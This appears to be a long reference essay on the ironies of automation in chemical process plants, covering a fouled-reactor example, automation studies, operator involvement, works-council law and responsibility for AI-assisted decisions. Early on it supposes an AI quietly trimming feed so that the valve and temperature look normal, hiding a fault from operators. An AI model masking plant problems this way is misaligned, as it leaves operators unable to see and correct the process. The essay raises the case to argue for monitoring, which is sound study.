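The operator first lost sight of the fault, although no device had malfunctioned and nobody had taken any authority away. Even an operator who noticed the valve opening further might not have understood why, since warm weather or a higher feed rate can have the same effect. When the alarm sounded, the operator could still cut the feed but had lost the cheaper option of cleaning the jacket during a planned stop. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the cooling system had been losing requisite variety for weeks while the plant kept meeting its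 goal.

A plain PID loop can cause all this. An AI could make it worse by trimming the feed a little each week to keep the valve from opening too far. The temperature and the valve would both look normal, and the only symptom would be slightly lower production, which might have many causes.

The remedy is to monitor how much the automation is correcting, as well as the result. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor their own variables for unusual movements, and said that they "should fail obviously". An alarm set at 70% valve opening would give about ten days' warning before the valve is fully open. An alarm on the heat transfer, calculated from the flow and the temperatures, would give five and a half weeks if set at 90% of the original value. The valve alarm is simpler but would probably also go off on hot days, when the water comes in warmer.

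### Evidence on the degree of automation

Bainbridge's argument has a testable consequence. As engineers automate more of a task, people should do better while the automation works and worse when it stops. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". ("DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over more of the functions or more of each one.)

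Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely this order correlated with the order of the results. A correlation of +1 means the measured result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
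| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Participants' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the trade-off. The results for workload and awareness were mixed, and in two experiments awareness even improved with more automation. Rankings also don't measure the size of an effect, so a small but statistically significant decline counts as much as a large one.

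The team also looked at the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing or recommending an action. In these, the correlation with normal performance was +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If this is right, advisory mode is less safe than it seems, because an AI that recommends 5% more feed is already recommending an action. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so there is very little evidence for the −0.90.

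Jamieson and Skraaning base their doubts about this review on its four experiments with non-students. In one, military personnel did worse at the routine task as automation increased. In another, air traffic controllers showed no relationship on any of the six measures. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four simulator studies of nuclear control rooms, which resemble those of chemical plants much more closely than most laboratory tasks do. Three of the studies came from the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway.

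In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Because they were unfamiliar with automation that ran the whole plant, the researchers searched the performance data, videos, logs and interviews for cases in which operators had lost track of what was happening. The researchers found 17 probable cases, but after experts reviewed these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

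Experts had classified six realistic scenarios from a 1998 study as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting and timing what the automatic devices did, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used. This raises the question of how a plant manager would know which side of the trade-off a given control room is on, though it doesn't refute the trade-off itself.

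The other two studies compared several degrees of automation for carrying out written procedures. In the first, at the French electricity company EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) and had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers working alone and in another as licensed operators. Either way, there were so few of them that the study could easily have missed a real decline.

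The second study, at Halden, used licensed crews and four degrees of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction. The effect was large, though only just significant (p = 0.05). They found none of the expected effects on workload or performance after a failure.

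Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the experiment, a plant valve failed to close, but the system that automated the procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong instructions. Automation designed to help people handle faults might well improve their performance as long as it keeps working.

They also objected to the measure of awareness. Operators reported how important various readings were at that moment, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a decline. Finally, the operators' ratings of whether they had fallen out of the loop did follow the predicted trend.

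The first objection seems to me the strongest, and it shows that the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Halden crews faced plant faults, comparable to a reactor losing its stirrer while the AI works normally, whereas the meta-analysis covered automation failures, comparable to the AI dropping out or wrongly raising the feed. Plants have to expect both. The Halden result is a good reason not to assume that more automation makes crews worse at handling plant faults, but it doesn't show how a professional crew copes when the automation fails. The fouled jacket has features of both, because the fault is in the plant but the automation hides it.

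None of these experiments can test the slowest part of Bainbridge's argument, the loss of long-standing skill. Students who learned a task that morning have no such skill to lose, and a licensed crew doesn't lose its skill during a simulator session. Some evidence comes from a survey question published by the Flight Safety Foundation. In 33% of 105 responses, pilots called the decline of traditional flying skills a significant issue in their daily flying. One respondent described relying increasingly on the automation as manual flying became rarer. These self-reports show that many pilots are worried, but they can't measure how much skill pilots have lost.

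The Weizenbaum Institute's *The ironies of automation* (2021) describes a factory experiment in which researchers in Potsdam had people set up, load and monitor highly automated machines. An assistance system told everyone exactly what to do, and one group also got a personal introduction to the whole work process. That group made more mistakes than the other at first and fewer in the final phase. Many in both groups found the system helpful but still wanted support from a person.

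That fits Bainbridge's view that instructions are no substitute for understanding the process. A company that measured only the first few hours would have concluded that the introduction was a waste of time. But these were initial findings, published without participant numbers or error counts, and the tasks were simple.

The newer evidence doesn't settle the matter either. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, people with AI advice reacted faster to simple faults but scored lower on questions about the state of the plant, which is roughly the predicted trade-off. Driving research is also divided. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found worse workload with partial automation than with manual driving, while others found about the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing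 Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, return to process equipment with an experimentally tested framework for automating steam generator operation.

### When automation adds to control

A defender of automation could say that Bainbridge compares a bored supervisor with an ideal manual operator who always knows what the plant is doing, whereas real manual operators are busy. Someone who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes all night has less attention left for the cooling jacket, so automating the valves might give them more control of the plant as a whole.

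Studies that Bainbridge cites provide some of the support for this. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator overall control was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they didn't also have to fly it by hand. They planned less far ahead when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was already dealing with them. A preliminary study of control rooms also linked highly controllable processes to less stress and better health, whether people or adequate automation controlled them.

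So the benefit seems to depend on workload and on what the operator does with the time. Another of Bainbridge's sources observed that people let the computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, but often overrode it when they were busy. This is nearly the opposite of what one would want. In one study, computer support made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

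A stronger argument for automation is that it can give earlier warning. The same AI that could hide a fouled jacket could also calculate the jacket's heat transfer every hour, which no operator would do by hand, and report the decline in week 2. That would improve three of the four conditions, since the operator would see the problem, know its likely cause and have weeks to respond. The operator would still need the authority to schedule the cleaning.

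I find this convincing for automation that informs people, but less so for automation that acts for them while giving them little information. A company can also easily cancel the benefit of a lighter workload by giving the operator a second reactor to supervise.

### Remedies and their evidence

Remedies, like automation, can worsen the problem they are meant to reduce. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call such a solution an irony and apply the idea to the main tools of human factors, which are training, procedures, design and automation itself. Bainbridge had already noticed one such case, in which companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

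**Displays that show what the automation is doing** have the best evidence. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of local devices such as controllers, interlocks and protections. In the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, the benefit did not reappear.

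The successful displays were similar to what an operator would need with the fouled jacket, such as a bar next to the temperature showing how much of the valve's range is left. The unsuccessful one was more like a screen on which an AI agent presents its plans. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of the leading design model for such agents, which comes from US military research. Performance only sometimes improved as predicted, and the effects on workload and awareness were mostly weak or absent.

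They also point out that some engineers use "transparent" to mean the opposite, automation so smooth that users don't notice it. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function like this, and they cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that it was deliberately made invisible. Two of these aircraft crashed after faulty sensor signals triggered wrong automatic responses.

Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less about a process if the display presented it so well that they never had to think about it. This was speculation, but it is worth testing before a plant replaces its trend charts with a single status light.

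**Regular manual practice** follows most directly from the argument but has surprisingly little evidence behind it. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea is "laughable", practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach a process's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies for diagnosing faults.

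On the reactor, operators might choose the feed rate themselves for an hour each shift while the AI's figure stays hidden. They would keep some feel for how the reactor responds, but the plant would lose a little production. Operators won't learn to handle a lost stirrer from an hour of steady running, though, and practice on a live plant carries risk. I expect combining short manual periods with simulated faults to work better than either alone, but this is a guess. The Potsdam result suggests also explaining the whole process to operators, and judging the training by their later performance instead of their performance on the first day.

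The sociologist Norbert Huchler recommends complementary adaptivity over assimilating adaptivity. The AI should support what people do differently from machines, instead of making the two more alike. For instance, an AI that can't hear the stirrer could ask the operator whether it sounds normal before raising the feed. This would improve the decision and keep the operator in touch with the process.

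The principle is attractive but doesn't specify when the system should adapt or to what. Bainbridge discussed a proposal for computers to detect which kind of skill an operator was using and change the display to match. She objected that nobody knew how confusing people would find displays that changed without their asking. Systems that shift tasks back and forth between operator and computer have a similar problem. Operators need to know at every moment which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they are unsure who is responsible for what, as can happen in a human team.

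**Bounded autonomy** limits the machine in advance. Schraagen developed the concept for weapons in *Bounded Autonomy*, which argues that no existing system is fully autonomous because each can adapt to only a small part of the real world's variety. The paper distinguishes platform autonomy (what a system selects and does once it is running) from mission autonomy (what people decide it should do and within which constraints). In the reactor example, the AI's choice of 5% would fall under platform autonomy, and the engineers' objective and permitted range would fall under mission autonomy.

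Limits of this kind hold even if the operator is distracted, which is a great advantage over remedies that depend on attention. But the control they preserve belongs mainly to the people who set them. Schraagen stresses that there may be hundreds of these people and that they do their work long before the system runs. Their control is little help to an operator who must take over suddenly, and Schraagen accepts that such handovers remain a problem when people have lost their skills.

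Limits can also become outdated. Suppose engineers allowed the AI to raise the feed by up to 10% when the jacket was clean. By the end of week 7, the cooling can't handle even a 2% increase, but the limit is still 10%. The limit would have to fall with the cooling capacity, which again requires measuring the fouling. Schraagen's account is conceptual and has no data on whether limits keep operators in control.

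**Steps that may not be delegated** are the newest proposal. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) start from Bainbridge's point that people are bad at monitoring reliable systems. They conclude that better training or interfaces can't fix this, and that designers should instead build in points where the software can't continue until a person has made the required decision.

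Lehle and Kaesmayr developed the idea for researchers who use AI to analyse texts. A person has to choose the relevant background knowledge, accept or reject the categories the AI suggests, and check the finished categories in discussion with other people. However capable the AI becomes, a step must stay with a person if the standard for doing it well is itself a product of human judgement. Lehle and Kaesmayr say they have not tested the effect on anyone's work, and that each new field has to identify its own steps.

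Few steps in a plant would meet their criterion. A good program may judge better than a person whether the jacket can remove the heat from 5% more feed, which is a question of physics. Deciding how much cooling margin to keep in reserve comes closer to meeting the criterion, because no measurement settles how cautious to be. Once the valve is more than 70% open, the software might therefore raise the feed only after the operator has recorded a reason for the valve's position and approved a smaller margin.

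In the example, that step would come in week 6, with ten days left. The operator would have to give an explanation instead of clicking, which is a reason to look at the jacket. The step could still become a routine in which everyone types "warm weather", so a plant that adopted it would have to compare the recorded reasons with what the maintenance crew finds when it opens the jacket.

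## How engineers, managers and operators divide authority over the AI

Somebody has to choose the valve opening above which an AI must stop and ask the operator. On the fouled reactor, a threshold of 60% would involve the operator in week 5, while 90% would do so only two or three days before the cooling runs out. An engineer probably chooses the threshold, and may not be on site when the valve reaches it.

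Much of the authority that seems to pass from the operator to the AI goes to the people who set its goals, choose its data and fix its limits. The AI selects each feed rate, but they decide what kind of feed rate it will select. Critics who say that Rammert's idea of hybrid constellations obscures unequal power could use this as their main example.

The choice of data is especially easy to miss. Suppose an engineer trains the reactor's AI on two years of records and first deletes 40 hours in which the stirrer was giving trouble, because they don't represent normal running. During those hours, the operators had cut the feed by a tenth. The deletion is reasonable, but it removes the AI's only examples of what experienced people do when the mixing is poor, and the operators may never hear about it. (The figures here and in the next paragraph are invented.)

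An engineer's choice also affects far more moves than an operator's. If operators change the feed 12 times a day and an AI changes it every five minutes, the AI makes 8,640 changes in a 30-day month, as many as the operators would make in almost two years. An engineer can influence all of those changes by setting one number.

Authority could also move downwards. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2014), a sociologist of work, reviewed research on factories with self-organising systems in *Wandel von Produktionsarbeit* ("The Transformation of Production Work"). Some of it suggested that planning would pass from managers and technical experts to the shop floor. Managers might even find the systems too complex to follow and leave their decisions to skilled operators or to the systems themselves. Hirsch-Kreinsen found the evidence ambiguous, and such factories were still mostly a vision in 2014.

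### Two Dutch plants

*Process industry disrupted* (Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, 2025) is an ethnography, based on observing people at work and talking to them. It covers a chemical plant where a data-analysis tool was still in development and a pharmaceutical plant that had recently introduced one. Both tools supported people's decisions, and neither controlled the process.

Four of the six companies suitable for the study dropped out because their managers found the research too academic or too exploratory. Most of the companies had no AI yet, and those that did weren't ready to let outsiders examine it. The remaining two may be more open than average, so the study could understate how often companies leave operators out.

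Because of the pandemic, operators gave the researchers tours by carrying a tablet around the site. The team held six interviews at each plant, as well as meetings with managers and developers. They list nine people at each plant, but only one at the chemical plant has the job title "operator", compared with three at the pharmaceutical plant. The companies didn't allow full publication of the transcripts, and some quotations are paraphrases from field notes, translated from Dutch.

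In spring 2020, a university researcher presented his tool to the chemical plant at an online meeting. The tool treated each part of the plant, such as a mixer or heater, as a block, and searched past data for relations between the blocks. He had wanted people with different jobs to attend, but the plant sent a plant manager, a production manager and a senior technologist, and no operators.

The managers were sceptical. One said that earlier data projects had either conflicted with what was physically possible or suggested adjustments of a few degrees that anyone who knew the process could have proposed. Everyone agreed that the tool was too immature to give operators suggestions, so the technologist would use it for troubleshooting and refine it.

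When asked why no operators had come, the technical staff said that operators had little access to video calls. The plant manager gave a better reason for keeping the tool from them. Operators sometimes raise the temperature based on experience, accepting some loss of efficiency, and they don't want a notification about it every half hour. Their work demands caution, and they have a healthy aversion to opaque technology. Engineers were eager to learn the tool and could turn its findings into concrete suggestions for the control room the next morning.

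Under this plan, authority would move to the engineers before any AI ran in the control room. The operators would receive the suggestions without having access to the tool, so they couldn't see which findings the engineers had discarded.

An engineer at the plant went further, saying that control panel operators "shouldn't change anything" unless something stopped or looked abnormal. Operators would then handle only stoppages and abnormal conditions, the work that watching prepares them for least, according to Bainbridge's argument. In another interview comment, an engineer estimated that only four or five of 30 operators really understood the process. The engineer said the others reasoned from experience, and that their tinkering was valuable because it gave engineers "a direction to automate".

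An engineer proposed automating the list of about twenty checks that the panel operator usually wrote out, but the engineers dropped the idea because people were so attached to the list. Bainbridge warned that people can copy down readings without taking them in, so the list may have been less useful than the operators thought. Writing it out may also have helped them build up their picture of the plant. The engineer, who laughed about the list, didn't seem to know whether it did.

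At the pharmaceutical plant, operators had the tool but mostly stopped opening it. This is based on the account of one senior operator, who used to log in every day, now did so less often, and was the only one still trying. The tool had been useful at first. It once emailed a warning that the acidity in a bioreactor was changing before the change was noticeable on the regular monitor, and the operator quickly fixed the problem.

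The operators were free to ignore the tool but apparently couldn't get it changed. It needed its own screen, which nobody could watch for eight hours, and a newer alarm for trends didn't show operators what it was for. The senior operator wanted a large overview screen, and the plant had the means to provide one but wasn't using them.

The plant's senior lead for data analytics largely agreed with them. She said that better models had to come before operators' skills, and that a model might signal that something needed attention without showing why. She also wanted operators to be able to disagree with the model. A process specialist said the plant used to present a model and ask operators to respond, but had recently started asking them which problems were hard to identify and whether a model could help.

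Vegter and colleagues describe three kinds of change and make a recommendation for each:

| Change | Meaning | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional | Companies settle people's roles and duties while they develop the tool | Involve operators in development |
| Relational | The tool may widen the power gap between engineers and operators | Let operators give feedback while the company introduces it |
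| Perceptual | The tool alters how operators perceive the process | Let operators adapt the tool |

The decisional change has the best support because the researchers watched part of it happen. The relational change is a forecast, because the engineers were talking about operators and automation in general, and their plant had not yet introduced the tool. Vegter and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small and may not generalise well. It can't show how common it is to exclude operators, or whether excluding them made either plant run worse.

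### Zuboff's pulp mills

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, studied a similar struggle over knowledge in the 1980s. Her fieldwork covered offices and factories, including three paper mills. Pulp mill operators had learned to judge the process partly by feeling and smelling the pulp. Computer control moved them into control rooms, where they had to work from data on a screen.

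Zuboff argued in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) that information technology can be used in two ways. It can automate, taking over work that people did, and it can "informate", her word for turning that work into information from which people can learn. The same system can do both. An AI that adjusts the reactor's feed also produces a detailed record of how the reactor responds, and managers can train operators to use this record or reserve it for engineers. (The reactor example is this reference's.)

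Her interviews include evidence of both outcomes. According to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s 1988 review, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some operators who relied completely on the computer no longer recognised a problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens. One worker reasoned that anyone who obeyed the computer could say "the computer is responsible, not me". Others found the work more interesting and better understood what they and their companies were doing.

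Zuboff thought that managers often chose automation because shared knowledge threatened their authority. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones reconstructs her theory from her book and quotes her description of a vicious circle. Managers limit workers' discretion because they don't trust them to be smart enough, and workers withdraw because they have no discretion, which seems to confirm the managers' view. Something similar could happen at the Dutch pharmaceutical plant if engineers took the unused tool as a sign that operators weren't interested.

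Zuboff argued in *Short-Circuiting New Technology*, a newspaper article from the same year, that it was unfair to put all the blame on managers, because companies still judged them by their traditional roles. Her book adds that companies could often justify new technology only as a replacement for labour. She expected the informing approach to be most valuable where a company had to keep learning, for instance because it did not yet fully understand its core process.

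Some engineers chose this approach even earlier. In the 1960s, Howe and Staples, who worked for a newsprint maker and an instrument supplier, described an information system for a newsprint machine. Its designers first studied closely how two similar machines were run. They aimed to keep the skilled operator in the control system and provide better information for faster decisions.

Zuboff's long fieldwork is good evidence that the technology didn't determine how companies used it. It can't show how often managers restricted information, or whether the mills would have done better by sharing it, because she didn't compare matched mills that took different approaches. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information systems journals that cited her book and concluded that its theory had never been tested. Of those articles, 153 cited the book only in passing.

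*The Emperor's New Information Economy* (Zuboff, 1996) was too optimistic in predicting that the managerial hierarchy would be gone in about 25 years. The Dutch fieldwork, which ended about 25 years later in early 2021, found that managers and engineers at a chemical plant still decided who would see a new tool.

Her distinction also needs some adjustment for AI. The computers in her mills made the process more visible to anyone who could read the data. A learning controller also records its moves, but it may not give reasons for them that people can understand. The Dutch operators' tool was meant to inform them, and it failed partly because it did not explain its alarms.

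### Reasons for limiting operators' discretion

The chemical plant's manager made a serious argument about safety, so not all of this was managers and engineers protecting their status. Operators learn scripts for possible situations so that everyone knows what to do and who is responsible, and every new tool alters the script. Someone experimenting with an unfamiliar model during an upset may neglect a procedure that works.

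Engineers also need to know what range the AI is using. If five shift crews could each change it, engineers would struggle to work out which change had caused a bad month, and the plant's safety study might assume a range no longer in use. If only a few operators understand the process, as the Dutch engineer estimated, it also makes sense to limit what the rest can change. But that engineer has an interest in the answer, and an engineer who has never worked a night shift will have gaps in their understanding too.

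These are good reasons to stop an operator from widening the AI's range during a night shift, but not to keep operators out of the meeting where engineers set the range, since a suggestion made there can't harm the process. The plant manager's example supports inviting them. Operators sometimes give up efficiency on purpose, and a developer who doesn't know this may build an AI that treats their judgement as an error.

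A company could also let operators narrow the range but not widen it. An operator who distrusts the reactor's stirrer might cut the largest permitted increase from 10% to 2% until an engineer reviews it in the morning. If the suspicion was wrong, the plant would lose a little production. Engineers would first have to check which direction is safe, because less feed is not always safer. In a furnace, for instance, the tubes can overheat if too little liquid flows through them.

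### Systems that instruct and systems that assist

In *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026) presents the division of authority as a design choice. A digital system can give workers strict instructions, which narrows what they may do and lowers the qualifications they need. He prefers the alternative, a system that assists workers and leaves them varied work from which they keep learning.

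Whether an AI assists or instructs operators is a separate choice from whether it runs in advisory or closed-loop mode. An advisory AI instructs operators if they have to enter whatever figure it recommends. A closed-loop AI could assist them if it handled routine feed changes, showed them its findings about the reactor and left them time to investigate the cooling.

Assistance depends on more than the software. Joint optimisation, a principle from the tradition of Trist's coal-mining research, means adjusting technology, people and organisation to one another instead of perfecting the technology first. At the pharmaceutical plant, a more accurate model wouldn't have helped much while operators had no time to watch a second screen and nobody put up the large screen.

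Hirsch-Kreinsen also criticises this tradition as "voluntaristic", meaning that it treats the design of work as more freely chosen than it is. It concentrates on the immediate workplace and neglects conditions such as competition, differences between industries and the money available. He says human-centred design brings economic benefits only in the long run, while its costs and risks come early and are hard to estimate.

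A company's payback requirement can decide which version of the AI it chooses, as an invented example shows. Suppose the assisting version of the reactor's AI costs an extra €150,000 for screens and training and saves €50,000 a year by preventing shutdowns. The company would gain €350,000 over ten years. But the investment would take three years to pay for itself, so a company that requires payback within two would turn it down, even if every manager involved wanted better jobs for operators.

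Some workers may not want more discretion. Hirsch-Kreinsen reports that low-skilled employees, such as those in logistics, often prefer predictable routines and have sometimes rejected group work. Skilled operators may feel differently, but finding out requires asking them.

His essay draws on selected literature and his own long involvement in German debates, and contains no new measurements. He explains convincingly why good designs are not put into practice, but does not show how often cost is the real obstacle. If he is right, recommendations like those from the Dutch study will have little effect on a company under financial pressure unless something obliges it to act on them.

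### Works councils in German law

German law obliges companies to listen to works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. According to *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), from the law firm Covington, the councils' rights over AI range from being informed or consulted to full co-determination, depending on what the system does and how the company uses it.

*KI Mitbestimmung* (2024) notes that a 2021 reform added AI to Germany's Works Constitution Act, while Austria's 1974 law doesn't mention it. German employers must inform and consult the works council about planned work processes, including the use of AI. *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (Schmidt, 2025) adds that the law treats an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI. These rights would probably have led the chemical plant to discuss its tool with employees' representatives,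 but they don't include a veto.

Co-determination is much stronger. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that the employer can act only with the council's agreement, and that an arbitration board decides if the two sides can't agree. Co-determination covers, among other matters, the introduction of technical devices, including software, that monitor employees. The courts read this broadly, requiring only that a device be objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that the courts have applied the rule even to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet.

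The reactor's AI would probably fall under this rule if it recorded which operator refused its advice and how quickly each one answered an alarm. But the rule exists to protect employees from unjustified surveillance. It doesn't obviously give the council a say over how the AI weighs output against cooling margin, or over how far it may raise the feed. The council's strongest right therefore concerns the data about operators, while the goals and limits that now determine much of their work may remain with management. (This application to the reactor is this reference's own.)

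The Act's provision on health protection looks like a better route to those limits. However, Buschmann and Klee's conference report, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Arbeitsrecht* (2025), records a speaker's doubts about applying it to AI. A council could still bargain, for instance by agreeing to let overrides be logged in return for a place at the meeting where engineers set the AI's range.

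Works councils have to approve an employer's guidelines for selecting people for hiring, transfer or dismissal. Möllenkamp, of the Lübeck labour court, explains that this requirement still applies when an AI generates the criteria, even if the employer doesn't know what they are. The rule doesn't cover process settings such as feed rates, but the same reasoning would apply to an engineer who said that the AI had chosen its own operating policy.

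Employers object to the breadth of these rights. BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, points to the mass of software updates companies face and wants co-determination only for devices intended for monitoring. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, proposes a materiality threshold. The complaint is fair, since negotiating over every minor update would waste everyone's time. But an update can change how an AI behaves without operators noticing, so a sensible threshold would still cover any update that alters the AI's objective, its limits or what it records about staff.

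There is little evidence that these rights change the AI itself. Covington expects them to affect timelines and deployment strategies, but this is advice to employers rather than a measured effect. CMS, another law firm, describes councils reacting defensively to anything called AI, and Hirsch-Kreinsen says that many councils resist digital systems because they see them as a way to replace jobs. This suggests that councils can delay or block a system. To find out whether they improve one, researchers would have to compare an AI's goals and limits before and after negotiations, or similar plants with and without a council. Councils that want to negotiate details can now start from HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), an annotated model agreement from a publicly funded research centre.

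Companies can also choose to involve operators, usually for their own reasons. *Worker Participation in Technological Change* observes that participation began as a way to make work better and fairer and became a technique for getting more out of new technology. A company with that motive may ask operators about alarms but not about staffing. Staffing was a concern at the Dutch chemical plant, where the manager said that nobody was losing their job but that he needed fewer new people. He also described a fear of being responsible for the whole plant with only three workers.

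Even so, a company that consults operators only to improve efficiency can give them real influence. The pharmaceutical plant began asking operators about their problems partly because it was unsure what its new models' output meant. Google's data-centre operators went further and defined the safety constraints the AI had to operate within, which is the clearest case so far of operators helping to set an AI's limits.

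## Who is responsible when people and AI act together

Google's data-centre operators wrote constraints that their AI had to obey, so they influenced every action it took afterwards. If one of those actions had damaged a server hall, that influence alone wouldn't mean they deserved blame or should pay for the repairs. After an accident, people tend to confuse four questions: what caused it, who decided on the step that led to it, who has to answer for it, and who is legally liable.

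The fouled reactor can keep these questions apart. Suppose that in the eighth week the cooling valve is 95% open, the feed goes up by 5%, and the operator reacts too late. The safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down at 95 °C, but hot vapour escapes through a leaking pipe joint and burns a contractor. (The accident is invented, and so far as this section applies anyone's ideas to the reactor, the application is this reference's own.)

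| Question | Advisory mode | Closed-loop mode |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the injury? | Deposits in the jacket, extra feed, leaking joint | The same |
| Who decided on the extra feed? | Operator, on the AI's recommendation | AI, within the process engineer's range |
| Who has to answer for it? | Engineer for the outdated range, manager if they postponed the cleaning, operator if they could have known about the fouling | Engineer and manager as before, operator only if they could have noticed the change and stopped it |
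| Who is liable? | Usually the company, perhaps also the AI's supplier | The same |

The deposits count as a cause because a cause needs neither a mind nor alternatives. Deciding requires alternatives, which the AI has. Answering for something means others can fairly demand reasons from you and blame you if the reasons are bad. Liability is a legal matter and often doesn't depend on blame. The company may have to compensate the contractor even if everybody behaved sensibly, and an engineer who was careless may pay nothing because the employer pays.

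Kropp and Renner use "accountability" for answering for what has already happened, and "responsibility" for the duty to bring about good results in future. On the reactor, someone should have been responsible for measuring the jacket's heat transfer from week 1. If managers ask only who is accountable, they will find out in week 8 that nobody had been assigned to measure it.

### Why shared agency doesn't mean shared responsibility

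Rammert can attribute agency so widely because, at the lowest level of agency, merely having an effect counts as contributing. Being answerable requires much more, as the philosopher Christoph Hubig explains in a chapter of *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, 2019).

Hubig gives five conditions for being a responsible subject. The subject acts under rules it has set or accepted, with real alternatives. It relates consciously to the world through what it knows and wants. It is the causal author of the action, can correct or abandon the action while carrying it out, and can justify it by some norm. The feed valve meets at most the causal condition. The AI also has alternatives and can correct its moves, but it can't justify them by a norm it endorses.

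Hubig makes the same point by dividing autonomy into three types. A system with operative autonomy chooses the means to a given end. A system with strategic autonomy also chooses among ends, under goals that people have set. Hubig's example is a system that plans a whole factory's production around late deliveries, failing machines and the limits of its workers. Moral autonomy is the freedom to accept or reject the principles themselves. People can delegate the first two types but not the third, and they remain responsible for having delegated. An AI can follow the rule "keep a tenth of the cooling in reserve" perfectly without accepting it in this sense.

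Hubig also claims that no artificial system could ever have the self-consciousness that moral autonomy needs. This is open to doubt, since he argues for it on conceptual grounds and it is hard to see what would test it. But the conclusion about the reactor doesn't depend on this claim, because a feed optimiser clearly lacks self-consciousness.

Having twelve contributors to a feed change doesn't make each one responsible for a twelfth of it. If the engineer knew that the range was out of date and the manager knew that the jacket needed cleaning, both can be fully answerable. If a technician hid a failed inspection from the other eleven, the technician may have to answer for nearly everything.

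Kropp and Renner argue instead that nobody can attribute responsibility to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises in the relations between them. In a case they condensed from two research projects, a patient they call Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively, wears a wristband and gets a warning when his stress rises. The wristband can't detect its own malfunctions. If bad warnings made Noah worse, no single person would have controlled the outcome.

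Nobody controls the whole, and the same would be true of many plants, but that doesn't mean nobody is answerable for a part. Kropp and Renner more or less concede this when they say that certain actors, none of them the AI itself, authorise the introduction of AI. They even call the organisation's decision to introduce it the decisive moment. They also warn that everyone in such a network may assume someone else is taking responsibility, which seems a good reason to name the people responsible in advance.

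Kropp and Renner's seven guidelines are more practical than their theory. One is that people should stay able to interpret or disregard the data, depending on the situation. Kropp and Renner compare this to pilots practising landings without the autopilot. Another is that designs should stay revisable, so that early technical choices don't fix later ones. On the reactor, that would mean an engineer could still change the AI's objective five years after the supplier installed it. The guidelines are based on reasoning about one kind of therapy, and Kropp and Renner don't present them as a definitive way to organise responsibility.

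### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias worked as a programmer before he turned to philosophy, and he starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operating manual tells the user what the machine will do, and so hands control over from manufacturer to user. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the user answers for the results, and if it has a flaw, the manufacturer does. (By "operator" he means whoever puts the machine to use, which might be a company or a control room operator.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

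1. People can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes the rules by which it acts.
3. Its programmer therefore can't predict or fully check its behaviour, and so doesn't control it.
4. Its operator doesn't control it either, if the machine knows more than the operator or works too fast for anyone to supervise.
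5. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs.
6. So there is a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

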